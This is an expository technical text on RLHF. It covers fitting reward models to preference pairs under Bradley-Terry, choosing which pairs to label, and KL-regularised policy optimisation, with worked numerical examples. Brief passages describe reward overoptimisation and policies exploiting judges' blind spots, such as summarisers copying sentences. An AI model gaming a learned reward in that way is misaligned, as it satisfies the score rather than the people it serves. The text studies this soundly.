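# Reward Models Fitted to Preference Pairs, and Policies Optimised Against Them

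## The pipeline in outline and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its output. In the standard form, a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of these judgements so that it can score any response. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well, or sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. They use the reward model's scores because judges could not read everything a language model produces during training. The main question about the method is whether judges still prefer high-scoring responses after the language model has been trained to produce them.

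### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens in turn. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each actual next token in a very large body of text. To generate text, a program draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it and repeats.

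This procedure does not distinguish an answer from any other plausible continuation. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

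Supervised fine-tuning closes part of this gap. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model is trained further on these demonstrations with the same next-token objective, usually with the loss computed only on the response tokens. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

Imitation has limits, however. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the next-token objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones.

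### Why people compare responses

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring each outcome with a number called the reward, and making high-scoring actions more likely. In a video game, the rules supply the reward, but for most other tasks somebody has to invent it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot meant to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be calculated from its sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write that function. A simple approximation often leads to behaviour that earns the reward without satisfying the person who wrote it. The same difficulty arises with text. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure for summaries, counts the overlap with a summary written by a person, and Stiennon and colleagues cite several critics who found that it correlates poorly with human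 judgement.

Training uses too many outputs for people to score them all. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a training run used two million sampled responses, while for the simpler tasks people made 5,000 comparisons. The reward model supplied all the other scores.

People can be asked to compare responses or to score them, for example out of ten. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent, finely graded scores, and tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful. Comparing is also easier than demonstrating. In their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that politeness, tone and harmlessness are hard to capture in a single "correct" response, though a reader can often say which of two responses does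 better. People can also judge behaviour they cannot perform themselves. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback from people who only had to recognise a good one. However, a comparison does not record how much better the preferred response is.

### One preference triple, from prompt to policy

Liu and colleagues take a running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL gave only the name of Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, but that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The judge preferred GPT-4's response.

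That judgement yields a preference triple (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected response. The triple does not include the reason for the choice. The judge may have cared about the correct name, the fuller sentence or the advice to check, and only a large number of other triples can distinguish between these reasons.

The reward model, r(x,y), is a learned function that assigns a single number to a response y to a prompt x. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number. Suppose that, before training on this triple, it gives the Ramaphosa response 0.3 and the Zuma response 0.1. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the difference into a predicted probability that the judge prefers the Ramaphosa response, σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55, where σ(t) =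 1/(1+e^(−t)). Since the judge chose that response, training adjusts the parameters to widen the difference. At a difference of 1.5, the predicted probability would be about 0.82. Because the same parameters score every response, the adjustment also changes the scores of responses that no judge has seen.

Developers next train the language model, now called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. The policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces response y to prompt x. Training starts from the supervised model, and developers keep a frozen copy of that model as the reference policy, π_ref. The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

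No judge takes part in this last stage. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts with human rankings to fit their reward model, and another 31,000 prompts without human labels to train the policy. All of the policy's gains at this stage depend on how the reward model generalises from old judgements to new text. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's responses and fitting a new reward model to them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later alternative, trains the policy on the triples in one stage, with no separate reward model.

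Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to judge model outputs, and describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of those labellers and of the researchers, not to human values in general.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

A reward model earns its accuracy on responses like the ones its judges compared. The further the policy moves from those, the less reason there is to trust the score. Developers therefore measure the movement, most often with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

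D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The formula takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become, and averages these logarithms over the responses that the new policy produces. If the logarithms are natural, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose a reference policy has only two possible responses, a good one and a bad one, each with probability 0.5. Training raises the good one to 0.75 and lowers the bad one to 0.25. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), which is 0.304 − 0.173, or about 0.131 nats. The order of the policies matters, since exchanging their roles gives 0.144. During training, developers usually subtract β times the divergence from the expected reward, so a move away from the reference policy is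 worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward by more than it raises the penalty. A larger β, called the KL penalty weight, keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

A policy can also change while the parameters stay fixed. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n responses independently from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The returned responses follow a new distribution, which has its own KL divergence from the reference policy. In the example with two responses, best-of-2 returns the bad one only if both draws are bad, which happens with probability 0.25, so it gives exactly the policy calculated above.

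Many papers state that best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is only an upper bound, and they used the case of two equally likely responses to show how loose it can be:

| n | Probability of the good response | Actual KL divergence (nats) | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
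| 2 | 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.99998 | 0.693 | 1.835 |

The actual divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.693, because the policy can at most return the good response every time, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the actual divergence when every response is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice. This is often the case for long answers from a language model, but not for short ones.

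### Origins

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for inferring the strengths of competitors from paired comparisons, an idea that also underlies chess ratings. Christiano and colleagues, extending smaller experiments from earlier in the decade, applied the Bradley-Terry model in 2017 to simulated robots and Atari games, where people compared video clips one or two seconds long. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues used it to summarise Reddit posts in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues extended it to a wide range of instructions in 2022. Later that year OpenAI announced ChatGPT, which it said it had trained with nearly the same procedure.

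In 2026 developers use both learned preference rewards and rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the reference or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends checkable rewards wherever the task allows them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained the model in 21 environments with checkable rewards, used a reward model fitted to human preference data throughout the same stage, and added a separate RLHF stage near the end.

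### Kinds of evidence

Claims about this pipeline rest on several kinds of evidence, and applying a result of one kind to another requires an extra assumption. A reward model may match judges' preferences on the pairs in a test set and still incorrectly score the unusual responses that a trained policy produces. A policy may win a trial with human judges because its responses exploit something those judges overlook. The word "reward" adds to the confusion, since it can mean the fitted score or what the score should measure.

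Theoretical results follow from stated assumptions. The bound of Beirami and colleagues holds whatever the reward function scores highly. This makes it dependable, but also means it cannot help determine whether a given reward model scores the right things highly.

Labels are measured by how often two judges agree, and reward models by how often they rank a new pair as a judge did. Both measurements describe agreement on a particular set of responses. Ziegler and colleagues warn that when a reward model trained on samples from the starting model has to score samples from a very different policy, its inputs shift substantially, so good agreement before policy training is weak evidence about the scores at the end.

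Trials in which people judge the finished policy avoid that problem, because the judges see its actual output, but using the same workforce that supplied the training labels creates another. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous". Success shows that the model fits those people's judgements, but not that the judgements captured what the researchers wanted. Their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labellers liked this, possibly because some of them used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

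Controlled experiments replace the human judge with a known function. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and labelled whichever continuation it rated more positive as the preferred one. The classifier's rating is the gold reward, which the experiment treats as the truth, and the reward model fitted to these preferences gives the proxy reward. Experimenters can plot both throughout training and see whether the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimisation. They can't plot the gold reward directly when the judges are human. But a classifier always rates the same text the same way, by a single standard, so these experiments are better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is with people.

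Reports from deployed systems show what developers do at full scale, with current models and real users, but they seldom isolate a cause. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) argues that most published recipes use a mixture of training datasets and so reveal only their combined effect. Similarly, when a reward model is used alongside 21 environments of checkable tasks, a better model at the end of the run is little evidence about what the reward model contributed.

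## Fitting a reward function to winning and losing responses

A preference triple records which response won, but policy training needs a number for each response. To infer these numbers, developers assume a simple account of how judges choose. Each response y to a prompt x has a fixed, unobserved score r(x,y). A judge perceives this score as r(x,y) + ε, where ε is random noise drawn anew for each response in each comparison, and picks the response with the higher perceived score.

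How often the better response wins depends on the shape of the noise. The Bradley-Terry model follows if ε has a standard Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve for which P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)). Write d for r(x,y) − r(x,y'). Response y beats y' when the rival's noise is at most ε + d. For a given ε this has probability exp(−u·e^(−d)), where u = e^(−ε). The variable u has density e^(−u) on the positive numbers, so averaging over it gives

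P(y beats y') = ∫₀^∞ e^(−u) · e^(−u·e^(−d)) du = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d)

The odds that y beats y' are e^d to 1. When d is 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, which gives y a 73% chance of winning. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model, in which each response has a distribution of possible scores. Bradley-Terry is the special case where all these distributions are Gumbel curves of one fixed shape.

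### The loss and its gradient

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters θ that make the recorded choices most probable. If the comparisons are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and averaging over the N triples gives the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ( r_θ(x,y_w) − r_θ(x,y_l) )

Write Δ for the difference inside the brackets. The gradient of the loss on one triple is

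−(1 − σ(Δ)) · ( ∇r_θ(x,y_w) − ∇r_θ(x,y_l) )

A training step moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The size of the step depends on the factor 1 − σ(Δ), which is the probability the model assigned to the loser being preferred.

| Score difference Δ | Probability given to the recorded choice | Loss | Weight 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
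| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The formula gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and almost none to pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. However, it does not separate the model's mistakes from the judge's. If a judge clicks the wrong button on an easy pair, a well-fitted model gives the recorded choice a low probability, so the bad label gets a weight close to 1.

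The weight never reaches zero either. Most preference datasets hold a single label for each pair, so a large enough network can keep lowering its training loss by pushing the scores of winners and losers further apart, even when the winner won by luck. Short training limits this, and Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the book on RLHF, gives a single pass through the data as the most common practice.

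### Three responses and 300 comparisons

Suppose judges compare three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt, 100 times for each pair. B beats A 73 times, C beats B 73 times, and C beats A 88 times.

Over all 300 comparisons, the net pull on each score equals the number of wins observed minus the number the model predicts. With all three scores at zero, the model predicts 100 wins out of 200 for each response. A actually won 39, B won 100 and C won 161, so the first step lowers A's score, raises C's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged. The pull is zero when the predicted wins match the observed ones. With A's score held at 0, this happens when B's is 0.995 and C's is 1.991, close to r = 0, 1, 2. The average loss falls only from 0.693 to about 0.511, and no model could do better on these counts, because the judges did not always make the same choice.

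The example also tests the assumption, since the fit must match three counts with only two free score differences. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain. The odds are 73 to 27 that B beats A, and the same that C beats B, so the odds that C beats A should be about 7.3 to 1. That is a probability of 88%, which matches the data. If C had beaten A only 73 times, no set of scores would have reproduced all three counts. The best fit would have been scores of about 0, 0.68 and 1.36 for A, B and C, which predict 66, 66 and 80 wins.

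This agreement is weak evidence for the Gumbel curve in particular. Normally distributed noise, tuned to give 73% for the two neighbouring pairs, predicts that C beats A 89 times in 100, and 100 comparisons are too few to distinguish 88 from 89. The two assumptions give clearly different predictions only for very unequal responses. If two responses are five such steps apart, the worse one would win about 7 times in 1,000 under Gumbel noise and about once in 1,000 under normal noise. A reward model's scores for very good and very bad responses therefore depend partly on a curve that ordinary preference data hardly test.

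### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves every difference unchanged, so (0, 1, 2), (−1, 0, 1) and (50, 51, 52) fit the 300 comparisons equally well. If judges only compare responses to the same prompt, the amount can vary by prompt, because replacing r(x,y) with r(x,y) + c(x) leaves every predicted probability unchanged for any function c(x).

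The general level of a trained network's scores on a given prompt depends on its initial parameters and how it generalises, because the preference judgements do not fix it. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence about which response is better. Zero does not separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones either, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* identifies the lack of a trustworthy threshold as a main weakness of these models. Theorists remove the ambiguity in proofs by convention. For example, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) requires the scores for each prompt to sum to zero in the simplest case it analyses.

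The scale of the scores is also a convention. Doubling both the true scores and the width of the noise would not change how often judges prefer one response to another. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that one could divide every score by a temperature parameter, which they set to 1. A difference between fitted scores therefore measures a difference in quality relative to how inconsistent the judges are. If a more careless group preferred B to A 62 times in 100, and C to B 62 times in 100, the fit would put A, B and C at about 0, 0.5 and 1. No one could tell from those two counts whether the judges were careless or the responses were close in quality. The scale matters in the next stage of training because developers have to choose the KL penalty weight β relative to it.

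### The network that computes the score

The example gave each response its own free parameter, whereas a reward model computes the score from the text. In the standard design, which Lambert describes, the network reads the prompt and response together and produces a hidden state at each token, which is a list of numbers representing the text so far. The scalar head, which replaces the token-prediction layer, computes the score by multiplying each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adding up the results.

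Developers compute the reward from the last token's hidden state because the network processes text from left to right, so only that state depends on the whole response. During training, the same network scores the winner and the loser separately, and the loss uses only the difference between the two scores. If the head adds a constant to each score, the constant cancels in the difference, so the loss has no effect on it.

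The reward is r(x,y) = η·φ(x,y), where φ is the hidden state and η is the weights of the head. Liu and colleagues give the length of φ as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. If φ stayed fixed, fitting the reward model would be logistic regression on the differences φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l). Developers usually train the rest of the network together with the head, so φ changes too, but most of the theory below assumes that φ is fixed.

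### Rankings and preferences of different strength

A judge who has read a prompt can rank several responses with little extra effort. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of 4 to 9 responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, and Lambert recounts that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples. The team instead put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine responses counted no more than a prompt with four.

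The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a single event, a series of choices in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. With scores 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the ranking C, B, A has probability

e²/(e² + e + 1) · e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.486

For two responses, the Plackett-Luce formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Zhu and colleagues proved that if judges follow the Plackett-Luce model, fitting full rankings and fitting pairs both converge on the true parameters, but fitting full rankings gives less random error with large datasets. Splitting a ranking into pairs wastes information because it treats the pairs as independent evidence. The researchers also cite advice against asking people to rank more than seven items.

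Many labelling schemes also ask how much better the winner is, but the standard loss ignores the answer. For Llama 2, Meta used these answers to set a margin m in the loss, −log σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. If a judge rates the winner 5 and the loser 2, the margin is 3, and the pair keeps a weight above one half until Δ reaches 3. With a margin, the score difference no longer gives the odds of winning. For example, with a fixed margin of 1 on every label, a pair that judges split 73 to 27 settles at a difference of about 1.6. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, as Lambert reports, the improvement shrank at larger scale.

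Margins from ratings depend on how each judge uses the rating scale. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the labeller judge which of two preferences, A over B or C over D, is stronger. The reward model's score difference for the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger one. The method treats this margin as a constant during the update, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

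In their experiments, they trained policies with DPO, using labels derived from existing AI ratings. The results depended on how they chose the preferences to compare. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the trained model classified held-out pairs most accurately, about 8 percentage points ahead of the nearest baseline. Pairing preferences at random, which gives strong preferences more weight, produced lower accuracy but better generated responses.

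### Ratings and written judgements

When judges give ratings, developers can fit r(x,y) to them by regression instead of using pairs. This fixes the level and scale of the score. But people struggle to rate consistently, and Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that raters can be inconsistent even when they agree on which response is better.

Reward models can also be trained on correctness labels instead of pairs. An outcome reward model predicts, at each token of a solution, whether the final answer will be right. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, which requires a label for every step.

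*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses preference pairs to train a reward model that gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The training loss uses the probability that a rating drawn for the winner exceeds one drawn for the loser. A wide distribution means the score is uncertain, and a distribution with two peaks can represent a response that divides judges. Training on pairs alone doesn't give the ratings an absolute meaning, so the method also uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for some responses, and trains the model to place its probability in the matching part of the scale.

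A generative reward model writes an explanation before its verdict. In the simplest version, a developer gives a general language model the prompt, two responses and instructions to explain which is better and then name the winner or declare a tie. Other developers train a model for this task. A person can read the explanation, but it may not give the real basis of the verdict. Pairwise judging is also awkward for best-of-n sampling. A scalar model scores each of 16 responses once, while a pairwise judge needs at least 15 comparisons to find a winner, and its verdicts may not form a consistent order. Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks, but in one comparison of 27-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, the generative model averaged 69.9 and the Bradley-Terry model 68.6.

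### Convergence when the true score is linear

Whichever network they use, developers need some reason to think that more comparisons bring the fitted score closer to the true one. Zhu and colleagues supply one under strong assumptions. Judges follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and the true score is θ*·φ(x,y) for a known, fixed list of d features. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ from n comparisons satisfies

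‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

The left side is the root mean square error in the predicted score difference, taken over the pairs that judges compared. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The constant C grows with the range of possible scores, in proportion to 2 + e^M + e^(−M), where M is the largest absolute value a score can have. This expression is about 5 for M = 1 and 150 for M = 5. When one response scores far higher than the other, judges choose it almost every time, so their choices give little information about the size of the difference.

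The guarantee covers only the kinds of difference that appear in the data. If the two responses in each pair were always in the same language, the comparisons would give no information about how language affects the score, and the fitted weight on language could take any value. Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted score performs badly no matter how large n is.

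### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, question whether reward models need Bradley-Terry. They contrast preference datasets with a public chatbot arena that used Bradley-Terry to rank 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. A reward model can therefore work only by sharing information between responses through their features.

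Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted in this way to fixed features converges on the true preference probabilities if the true reward function is smooth, but convergence is slow when there are many features. Up to logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, s measures smoothness and regularity, and d is the number of features. With s = 10 and the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, doubling the data would reduce the bound by less than 0.2%. The theorem therefore cannot explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons, unless only a few directions among those features matter.

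They mainly argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Any increasing transformation of the true score keeps that order, so best-of-n sampling would return the same response. The model therefore doesn't need to produce good probabilities, and a simpler method may do. They split each pair into two examples, one labelled a winner and the other a loser, and train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward.

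For A, B and C, this method uses only the overall win rates, which are 39, 100 and 161 out of 200. The log-odds are −1.42, 0 and 1.42. The order is the same as in the Bradley-Terry fit, but neighbouring responses are 1.42 apart instead of 1. The method works here because every response was compared with each of the others equally often. A mediocre response compared only with weak ones would get too high a score.

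The argument applies better to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning, where the policy maximises an average score minus a penalty, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. If responses A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2, always giving B earns the same average score as giving A and C half the time each. Squaring the scores to 0, 1 and 4 keeps the order but gives the mix of A and C a higher average than B. The argument's theoretical guarantee is also narrow, because it requires the model to agree with more than 85% of the judges' labels, which is impossible when over 15% of the labels are wrong.

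To compare Bradley-Terry with the classifiers, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models served as the simulated judges. Their error rates ranged from 5% to 38%, with more errors on close pairs. Each fitted model then selected the best of 500 responses, and the simulated judge scored that response. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that, the classifiers did better, and with a fixed level of noise they stayed ahead at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

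In the tests of label noise, the classifiers outperformed the Bradley-Terry model even though it correctly described how the labels were generated. The simulated judges chose the better response with a probability that was a logistic function of the score difference, as Bradley-Terry assumes. Its disadvantage must therefore come from fitting noisy, limited data. However, the experiments fitted small models to fixed features, and the result may not carry over to the usual practice of training the whole network.

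In the same study, models also improved when the simulated judge compared responses to different prompts, and the improvement was largest when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. Comparisons across prompts would in theory determine the offsets c(x) relative to one another. A simulated judge can compare an answer about cooking with one about tax law by comparing two numbers, but it is unclear what a person would be judging. If the simulated judge had learned from same-prompt pairs, its own offsets would also be arbitrary.

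### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating another response costs far less than paying a person to compare two, so developers can produce many candidate pairs and label only the most useful. Several papers from 2026 propose ways to choose which pairs to label, starting from the principle that a label is most informative when its outcome is hard to predict. One label's information about a reward difference Δ is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is 0.25 at Δ = 0, 0.105 at Δ = 2 and 0.007 at Δ = 5.

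Earlier methods mostly labelled the pairs whose estimated difference in reward had the widest margin of error. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose the estimated difference lies between 1 and 5 for one pair, and between −0.5 and 0.7 for another. The first interval is wider, but only the second contains zero, which leaves the winner in doubt. Their rule subtracts the size of each estimated difference from the half-width of its interval, and labels the pair with the largest result.

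They prove that the saving can be large. For d unrelated pairs, all with a difference of 1 except one with a small difference e, choosing by width requires on the order of d/e² labels, against d + 1/e² for their rule. With 100 pairs and e = 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In tests on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with a fixed language model and a trainable head, the rule was consistently more accurate than five alternatives. However, getting every winner right is different from getting a good policy, because the rule spends most of its labels on pairs of almost equally good responses, where it matters little which one the policy prefers.

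Sun and colleagues found that reward models often failed to improve the selected responses when each training pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, but worked well when each pair consisted of the best and the worst. This also seems to conflict with labelling close pairs, but the formula for information explains much of the difference. The information a label gives about the parameters depends on both σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) and how much the features of the two responses differ. Two near-copies have almost equal scores, but comparing them gives almost no information because their features barely differ. The most useful pairs contain responses that differ in many ways but whose winner is still hard to predict.

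Han and colleagues choose pairs by their expected effect on the final policy. Assuming that the policy is trained with DPO, they prove upper and lower bounds on how far it falls short of the best achievable policy. Both bounds are proportional to (1/n)·tr(I·Σ⁻¹), where n is the number of labels, I describes how strongly each parameter affects the policy, and Σ describes how well the labelled pairs cover that parameter. A good selection therefore concentrates labels on parameters that strongly affect the policy and that other pairs cover poorly. In simulations where the true reward was known, their method reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with one earlier method and by 58% to 61% compared with another. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's dialogues, their selection won more comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 than an arbitrary selection of the same size.

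Other methods alternate between labelling and fitting. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) takes prompts in batches and estimates lower and upper bounds on each candidate response's reward. It uses these bounds to choose two responses per prompt for labelling, and updates the reward model before the next batch.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that when a language model supplies the labels, errors that cancel out over ordinary pairs may not cancel out over selected ones, because selection changes the mix of comparisons. Suppose the judge favours longer responses. In a random sample, the longer response may be the better one about as often as the worse one, so the errors roughly cancel. But a rule that happens to select pairs with a long, weak response and a short, strong one would collect mostly wrong labels, all pushing the reward model towards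 length. Comparing the judge's labels with people's on a random sample of pairs would not reveal the problem.

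## Optimising a policy against the fitted reward

Once they have a reward model, developers look for a policy that scores well under it without moving far from the reference policy. For each prompt x, the standard objective is

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and training maximises its average over prompts. The second term does more than guard against errors in r. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without it the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. This would happen even if r measured people's preferences perfectly. The language model would lose its variety, and its probabilities would no longer show how uncertain it was.

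### The best policy in closed form

Suppose for now that the policy can be any distribution over responses. Give each response the weight w(y) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), and let Z(x) be the sum of these weights over all responses. The policy that maximises J is then

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets it out in full. By the definition of w, r(x,y) equals β log(w(y)/π_ref(y|x)). Substituting this into J cancels the π_ref terms and leaves −β · E_{y∼π}[log(π(y|x)/w(y))]. Since w = Z·π*, this is

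J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Responses A, B and C from the earlier example have fitted scores of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it usually gives the worst one. At β = 1 the weights are 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739. Dividing them by their sum, 2.154, gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

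| Policy | A | B | C | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, a policy that always gave C would score 2 − 2.30 = −0.30 on the objective. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.50, and the optimal policy scores 0.77.

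The formula implies that the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds between two responses by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their scores. The reference policy gives C one sixth as often as A. Under Bradley-Terry, judges prefer C to A by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so at β = 1 the optimal policy gives C about 7.4/6, or 1.2, times as often as A.

Korbak and colleagues read this closed form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They argue that this explains the method's success better than reward maximisation does, because staying close to a target distribution keeps the model fluent and varied. They concede that their account gives little help in choosing β and does not explain why, in one group's training runs, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The closed form does give that pattern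 when the reference policy's scores are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is s, the optimum gains s²/β in average score at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√2 times the square root of the divergence.

DPO solves the formula for r to express the score in terms of the policy, so it doesn't need a separate reward model.

### Shifts and changes of scale

Preference labels do not fix the overall level of the scores on a prompt, but the optimal policy does not depend on that level. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies each weight and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), which cancels. For example, scores of (0, 1, 2) and (50, 51, 52) lead to the same policy.

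The scale of the scores does matter, because the policy depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. In the earlier example, the more careless judges' labels gave fitted scores of about 0, 0.5 and 1 for the same three responses. At β = 1 those scores give probabilities of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, the same as the careful judges' scores give at β = 2. The policy therefore stays closer to its starting point when the labels are noisier, even though the responses are just as good and the developer has changed no setting. A reward model that has overfitted and pushed the scores of winners and losers too far apart has the same effect as a smaller β. A value of β that worked with one reward model may therefore be much too strong or too weak with the next.

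### Training with sampled gradients

Developers cannot compute π* for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. The network may not be able to represent π* exactly either. They approach it by adjusting the policy's parameters in small steps, using the identity ∇π = π∇log π, which turns the gradient of the average score into something that a program can estimate from samples:

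∇E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] = E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

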